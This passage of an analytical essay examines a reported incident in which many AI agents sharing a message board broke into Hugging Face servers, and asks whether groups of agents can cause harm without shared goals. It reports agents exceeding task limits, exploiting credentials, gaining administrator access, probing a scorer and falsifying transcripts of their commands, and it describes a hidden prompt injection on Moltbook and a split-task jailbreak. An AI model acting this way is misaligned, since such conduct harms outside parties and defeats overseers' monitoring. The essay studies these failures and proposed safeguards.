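The essay also draws a comparison with a robot in an Isaac Asimov story that runs a power station perfectly while believing its energy converter is a god. The robot's religion is an "operative fiction", a false account that still guides competent action. Words such as "collective" and "sacrifice" could have worked this way on the board, helping agents distribute work and risk whether or not the words described anything real.

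According to the essay, human observers have the same habit. An agent that uses the last of its budget to help others resembles a person making a sacrifice, but the comparison also implies loyalty and death, for which there is no evidence. The essay raises a similar objection to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's interpretation of the agents' cooperation, which drew on theories of how copies should reason. Learned habits of teamwork or ordinary helpfulness could have produced the same cooperation.

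The essay concludes that the agents clearly made their own plans and, to a significant degree, organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. This seems the best of the three descriptions because it includes the self-organisation that Khlaaf's account tends to omit, but not the inner lives that Patel attributes to the agents.

Some of what the agents left behind supports Patel's comparison. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and began signing messages cryptographically, as agents in the first wave had done. Knowledge had therefore passed to agents that arrived after most of its inventors had stopped running. But agents can inherit knowledge through a shared folder if they find its contents useful, without regarding themselves as a people with a history.

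### An experiment to separate the causes

To test whether an agent's narration matters, Contraptions proposes changing the narration, keeping everything else roughly the same, and seeing whether the agent's actions change. Researchers could extend this test to separate the effect of a story from the effect of being in a group.

Every agent would attempt the same impossible hacking task in a simulated network, where it could find a working login for a simulated outside company. Some agents would work alone and others in groups of ten with a message board. In each setup, half would read a neutral description of their situation, and half would read that they belonged to a collective whose members help one another and keep their promises. The experiment would measure the share of agents that use the login.

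Two precautions matter most. Groups may invent a collective story even if nobody gives them one, so the neutral groups' board should accept only technical entries, such as a command and its result. Agents working alone should also receive a log of the groups' technical discoveries. Otherwise, groups might break in more often just because they know more.

The main quantity of interest is the interaction, meaning the extra effect that the story has in a group:

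interaction = (group with story − group without) − (alone with story − alone without)

The rates below are invented to show how different causes would appear in the results.

| Main cause | Alone, no story | Alone, story | Group, no story | Group, story | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 50% | 52% | 55% | 57% | 0 points |
| The story by itself | 10% | 40% | 12% | 42% | 0 points |
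| The group by itself | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| The story combined with the group | 10% | 15% | 30% | 60% | 25 points |

In the last row, the story raises the rate by 5 points for agents working alone and by 30 points for agents in groups, so the interaction is 30 − 5 = 25 points. The story can still be harmful when the interaction is near zero. In the second row, it raises the rate by 30 points both for agents working alone and for agents in groups.

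Researchers should also report the rates themselves, because the size of the interaction depends on how they measure change. If a story raised the rate from 10% to 20% for agents working alone and from 30% to 60% for agents in groups, its effect would be 20 points larger in groups, even though it doubled both rates. Researchers would also need many separate groups, because ten agents that read the same board influence one another and don't count as ten independent results.

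Further versions could test the remaining explanations. Researchers could tell some agents the truth about the scorer. If those agents stopped looking for outside credentials, the false belief probably drove the search. To test cooperation between copies, researchers could compare groups running a single model with groups running several. To test weak boundaries, they could put the same suggestion in the agent's own notes in some runs and in a message from a named peer in others. OpenAI could also compare versions of a model saved before and after cooperative training.

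In the partial re-creation of the attack reported in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, a belief about the task, not about belonging to a group, prompted GLM 5.2 to exceed the task's limits.

In preliminary follow-up experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. It found that the software and system prompt of its coding product, Codex, could cut this behaviour to less than 1% of its level under the simpler prompts used for research models. The comparison changed the software and the wording together, so the effect of each is unclear. But the tasks came from the same test, which is strong evidence that a hard or impossible task does not lead to a break-in under every set of instructions.

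## Can a group do harm when no member has a stable objective?

On 4 July 2026, a week before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents brought down the company's internal software store by using it too heavily. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any agent wanted this, and the agents relied on the store for their own work. A group can therefore do harm that no member intends, and its members don't need stable objectives to do it. Besides overuse, this can happen when agents carry out a plan that others left behind, obey an order that its writer meant as part of a story, or act for a person who uses the story to direct them.

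### Small steps that add up

Suppose 100 agents share an online service, and each can check it for new data every minute instead of every hour. When an agent checks more often, its owner gains 1 point, but the service slows and the 100 owners lose 2 points in total, or 0.02 points each. The agent's owner still comes out 0.98 points ahead, so an agent that considers only its own owner will check more often. If all 100 agents do so, each owner gains 1 point and loses 2, and so ends up worse off even though every agentacted in its owner's interest.

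Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that AI agents can produce disastrous results together even when they are capable, do what their owners want and have very similar objectives. Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, supports this mainly with theoretical work.

The 4 July outage is a real case of overload, which OpenAI attributes to sustained heavy traffic from many agents. The agents were not otherwise harmless, since some had exploited a flaw in the store on 26 June to gain administrator access. The attack on Hugging Face is a weaker example of small steps adding up, because many of the steps, such as running commands on another company's servers, were harmful by themselves.

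### A plan that outlasts its agents

An agent can leave an unfinished job in a shared record, where a later agent does the next part and writes down the result. No single agent has to follow the plan from beginning to end, as long as each agent that reads the record considers the job worth continuing. PHASEONE10841's handover to its successor on OpenAI's message board worked this way. Other projects on the board involved more agents.

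Agents used automatic messages, or "trip-wires", to study the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the technique had a few successes on the morning of 9 July and then largely died out. PHASEONE[big] later read the early reports and revived the research. The next attempts, on 10 July, failed. On 11 July, URI23816B recovered part of the scorer's command, which later agents used to aim their trip-wires more precisely.

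The work on falsifying transcripts developed similarly. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent called GSTX[big] published code that added invented text to the start of a command's output. At about 02:00 on 11 July, LLDPC756D found a way to hide the real output as well. About six hours later, DAVJUL7 replaced the program that ran commands, so a transcript could show a command that had never run. At least a dozen agents contributed to this research, and nearly a hundred replicated the results.

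These cases show that a project can continue when the agents working on it change, but it may still have depended on a lasting aim, because PHASEONE[big] coordinated work for days and the agents were all trying to pass the same test. Researchers could test whether a lasting aim is necessary by leaving an unfinished plan in a shared record and seeing whether agents with unrelated tasks take it up.

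### An order that another agent takes literally

When an agent writes a line in character, its context contains the scene that explains the line, but another agent may receive only the line. If it looks like an order, the second agent may carry it out as part of its ordinary work, even if neither agent has the result as a goal.

The Church of Molt's induction script on Moltbook comes close to this, because it turned religious theatre into commands for an agent to run on its owner's computer. There is no report that the script did any damage. On OpenAI's board, one agent gave another permission to take down its own target program if it would accept "permadeath", a video-game term for a character's permanent death. The second agent noted that it had an "explicit yes if accept permadeath" and decided to go ahead. If the experiment failed, it would be unable to recover the target and would almost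 certainly fail its task.

However, the first agent probably meant what it wrote and used the game term as jargon. The accidental post under another agent's name on 13 July is a clearer example of an order with no intention behind it. There appears to be no published case in which an agent wrote an order in play and another did serious harm by obeying it. This route to harm is plausible but has weaker evidence than overload or inherited plans.

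### A person who steers the agents

A person can supply a stable objective and have agents that don't share it carry out the actions. A story helps because it gives the agents a reason to take part, and because the person can repeat it under many names until it seems to come from a movement. The "liberation" appeals on Moltbook probably came from somebody's scripts, though few agents went along with the appeals.

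Zhang and colleagues describe another Moltbook post that contained, in text that web pages don't display, an instruction for any agent that read it to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and its username. The replies would have given the poster a list of agents that obey instructions they read, and the poster could then have sent those agents something more harmful.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers can't make groups of agents safe by working on models alone, because a platform's design also affects which attacks succeed. They note that attack posts had an average score of 309, about six times that of ordinary posts. But the four highest-scoring attack posts received more than half of all the points given to attack posts, and their votes may have been inflated. Comments are probably a better measure of interest, and attack posts received about twice as many as ordinary ones.

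The evidence is stronger that a person can combine models to do what none of them would do alone. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker divided harmful tasks between two models. The attacker used Claude 3 Opus for the difficult parts that looked innocent, and a weaker Llama 2 model with its safeguards bypassed for the parts Claude would have refused. When the goal was to produce code with security holes, individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination 43% of the time. The attacker didn't need a story, because Claude received only the parts it wouldn't refuse.

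That experiment supports the prediction that a group can have dangerous abilities its members lack. When Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025, there was much less support for the prediction that a group can also have a goal that none of its members has. They compare such a group to a termite colony, which builds a mound even though it is unhelpful to describe any single termite as trying to build one. They also imagine moderation bots that together shift the political views of a site's users, while each bot only filters posts or increases engagement. But they say in a footnote that they know of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

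### Is the group itself an agent?

OpenAI's message board may be the best candidate since then. To judge it, we need a definition of a group agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential one in *Group Agency* (2011), and List applies their ideas to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He defines an intentional agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. The beliefs and goals don't have to be conscious, so a company can qualify.

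List argues that we have good reason to treat a group as an agent if we can't explain its behaviour otherwise. Economists explain what firms do by attributing aims to them, but attributing a shared aim to all the pedestrians on a street wouldn't help explain what they do. List also doesn't count workers on strike as a group agent, because they act together but each remains a separate agent. By this standard, the strikers on Moltbook would not have formed a group agent even if their strike had succeeded.

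The board had something like shared beliefs, since its members treated the strict scorer as a fact and revised their theories about crashes. It also had projects that continued as agents came and went. But we can explain much of its behaviour by the fact that each agent wanted to pass and was reading the same messages. The board also had no reliable way to settle disagreements, and agents ignored requests to pause and overwrote one another's work. Some of the small teams come closer to List's definition. The team that restored a missing file had an owner, a rule about who could write to the shared location and a procedure for objecting, and what it did is hard to explain without mentioning these.

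The essay *Liquid intelligence* goes further and suggests treating the whole collective as "one fragmentary agent powered by many AI models". It argues that training rewards the model that produced the text, not the individual agent, and so does little to teach the model a firm boundary between itself and others. This could explain why agents helped one another but didn't tell humans what was happening. The agents' concern for their own budgets counts against this idea, which the essay presents as unproven.

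In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. This kind of account may suit the board as a whole better because it can explain cooperation without assuming an additional agent.

### How a group can approve what its members reject

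Suppose that before launching an attack, a program asks three agents to vote on two statements, "the credentials may be used" and "the target is in scope". The attack requires both, so an agent supports the attack only if it accepts both.

| | The credentials may be used | The target is in scope | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
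| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each statement passes by two votes to one. If the program acts on those results, it launches the attack, although two of the three agents reject it and would have voted against it if asked directly. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both statements and rejects what follows from them, so the group can't follow the majority on all three questions without contradicting itself.

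If there were a third requirement, such as "the attack will do no lasting damage", the group could even approve an attack that every member opposes. If each of the three agents rejects a different requirement, every requirement still passes by two votes to one.

List cites formal results showing that the problem is general. A group can't always keep its views consistent if it settles each question by looking only at what its members think about that question. In extreme cases, the group ends up with a view that none of its members holds.

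Agents that share a record could have this problem even without voting. Agent B might record that the credentials may be used, and agent C that the target is in scope. A new agent then reads both entries and attacks the target, which B and C would each have refused to do. None of them needs an objective beyond finishing its own step. Letting any agent veto the final action would help, but only if B and C are still running and have time to respond.

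The dilemma does not seem to explain the attack on Hugging Face. The agents joined one at a time, and many took part after recognising that the target was out of scope.

### Is an objective always present somewhere?

A sceptic could reply that harm like this always comes from an objective, even if no agent has a lasting goal of its own. The objective may instead lie in the model's training, the task or the intentions of whoever set it.

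*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, makes a version of this argument about training. It argues that when companies train agents on tasks such as coding and hacking, the agents develop goals based on success. An agent comes to "want" to complete its current task, to do the kinds of things that worked before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general. The post calls the incident a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing such goals in ways its creators did not intend.

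This is largely right about OpenAI's agents. They consistently aimed to pass ExploitGym and pursued that goal for days by many different means. The model behind most of the activity had also broken rules to complete unrelated tasks in training, which suggests a tendency that persisted across tasks. The attack is therefore not an example of harm by agents without objectives.

But no agent began with the goal of attacking Hugging Face. If OpenAI had listed its agents' goals on 7 July, it would have found tens of thousands of agents trying to pass the test. It could not have used that list to tell the 700 agents that joined the attack from the many that never used the board. To predict the attack, OpenAI would also have needed to know which tasks were impossible, that the agents could exchange messages, and that one of them would find a way into Hugging Face's servers.

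Training explains less well why some agents risked their own results. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and credentials that might be useful to the collective. Rewards in training might explain this too, but if a theory explains both an agent that protects its score and one that sacrifices it, we can't use it to predict which an agent will do.

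The objection that an objective was present is true of the outage but unhelpful. Every agent had a task, but no task included crashing the store, and OpenAI didn't want that either. An inspector could have approved every objective involved and still missed the danger. The objection is most useful when a person is steering the agents, because that person holds the whole harmful aim and investigators can look for them.

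### Who is responsible?

List discusses cases in which it is hard to find anyone to hold fully responsible for a harm. He uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a *responsibility gap*. Such a gap exists when an agent that we don't hold responsible for its actions does something for which a person would be fully responsible, and no one else is fully responsible for it.

List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that a group's responsibility doesn't reduce to that of its members, and that this supports holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List thinks holding the company itself responsible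 could have closed that gap.

For AI systems, List assigns responsibility to people who knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but the company approved restarting the tests, built the isolation that failed, and trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate. List doesn't accept unpredictability alone as an excuse, and there had been warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't recognise the significance of this.

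Perhaps no single employee knew enough to foresee the attack. List's conditions for holding an agent responsible are that it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and controls its choices. A company can meet the information condition even when the information is scattered among its staff. OpenAI is therefore a better candidate for responsibility than any one employee. It is also a better candidate than the agents, some of which judged the attack wrong but carried on, or the board, which has no money to pay compensation.

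Criminal liability is less certain. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that the crime lies in *knowingly* hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Under strict liability, an owner or operator would have to pay compensation for the harm even if they weren't at fault. List suggests this for AI systems that can't be responsible agents themselves.

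He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, can take responsibility for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding for current technology, and that transferring liability to a group fills the gap only if there is an independent reason to hold that group responsible. OpenAI's decisions provide such a reason in this case.

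Assigning liability would be harder on a platform like Moltbook, because the agents have many different owners. Suppose 1,000 agents overload a service that would have failed with 900. Each owner can truthfully say that the service would still have failed without their agent. A court could divide the cost among the owners according to each agent's share of the traffic, or make the platform's operator pay, since the operator can limit the total traffic.

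Either approach needs reliable records. List discusses a proposal to give AI systems an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to falsify their transcripts, so the recorder would have to be out of their reach. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls this basic security engineering and argues that we should look for failures in monitoring and system design before looking to the model's values for an explanation.

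### Changing the model or changing the environment

A developer can retrain a model or change the environment that its agents share. Each approach leaves part of the problem in place.

| Source of harm | What may remain after retraining one model | What may remain after changing the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps that add up | Traffic from agents on other models | A habit of using whatever capacity is available |
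| A stored plan | The plan, which another model can read | A tendency to look for a new place to share plans |
| An order taken literally | The order, which other models may obey | A readiness to obey orders that arrive another way |
| A person steering the agents | The person, who can use a different model | The person, who can move to a different platform |

The July incident provides evidence about both approaches. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the store after the outage, it also blocked one route to administrator access and removed exposed credentials. Rebuilding the store erased the agents' record but not their disposition to create one, and by 17:00 UTC on 8 July, less than a day after the next tests began, agents were again using the store to communicate.

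The reverse happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different model used what earlier agents had left in the store. Locking away the earlier agents' model would not have removed what those agents had already written.

Neither episode was a controlled experiment. The rebuilt store still allowed agents to leave text for one another, so we can learn little from the July tests about what would happen if OpenAI closed that channel completely. Closing it might not be enough, because Wijk and colleagues found that a small share of the agents' communication went through outside services, including datasets on Hugging Face. Parts of a plan could survive there even if OpenAI erased everything in its own store.

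OpenAI is now isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is also rewarding agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, which addresses the problem of many agents continuing to search when their tasks were impossible.

Monitoring could catch some of what these changes miss. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A monitor that reads one agent at a time could also miss an overload like the one on 4 July, since each agent's requests might look ordinary. OpenAI would have to watch the total traffic on the store to catch that. Hammond and colleagues similarly say that safety tests should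 examine what models can do together as well as alone.
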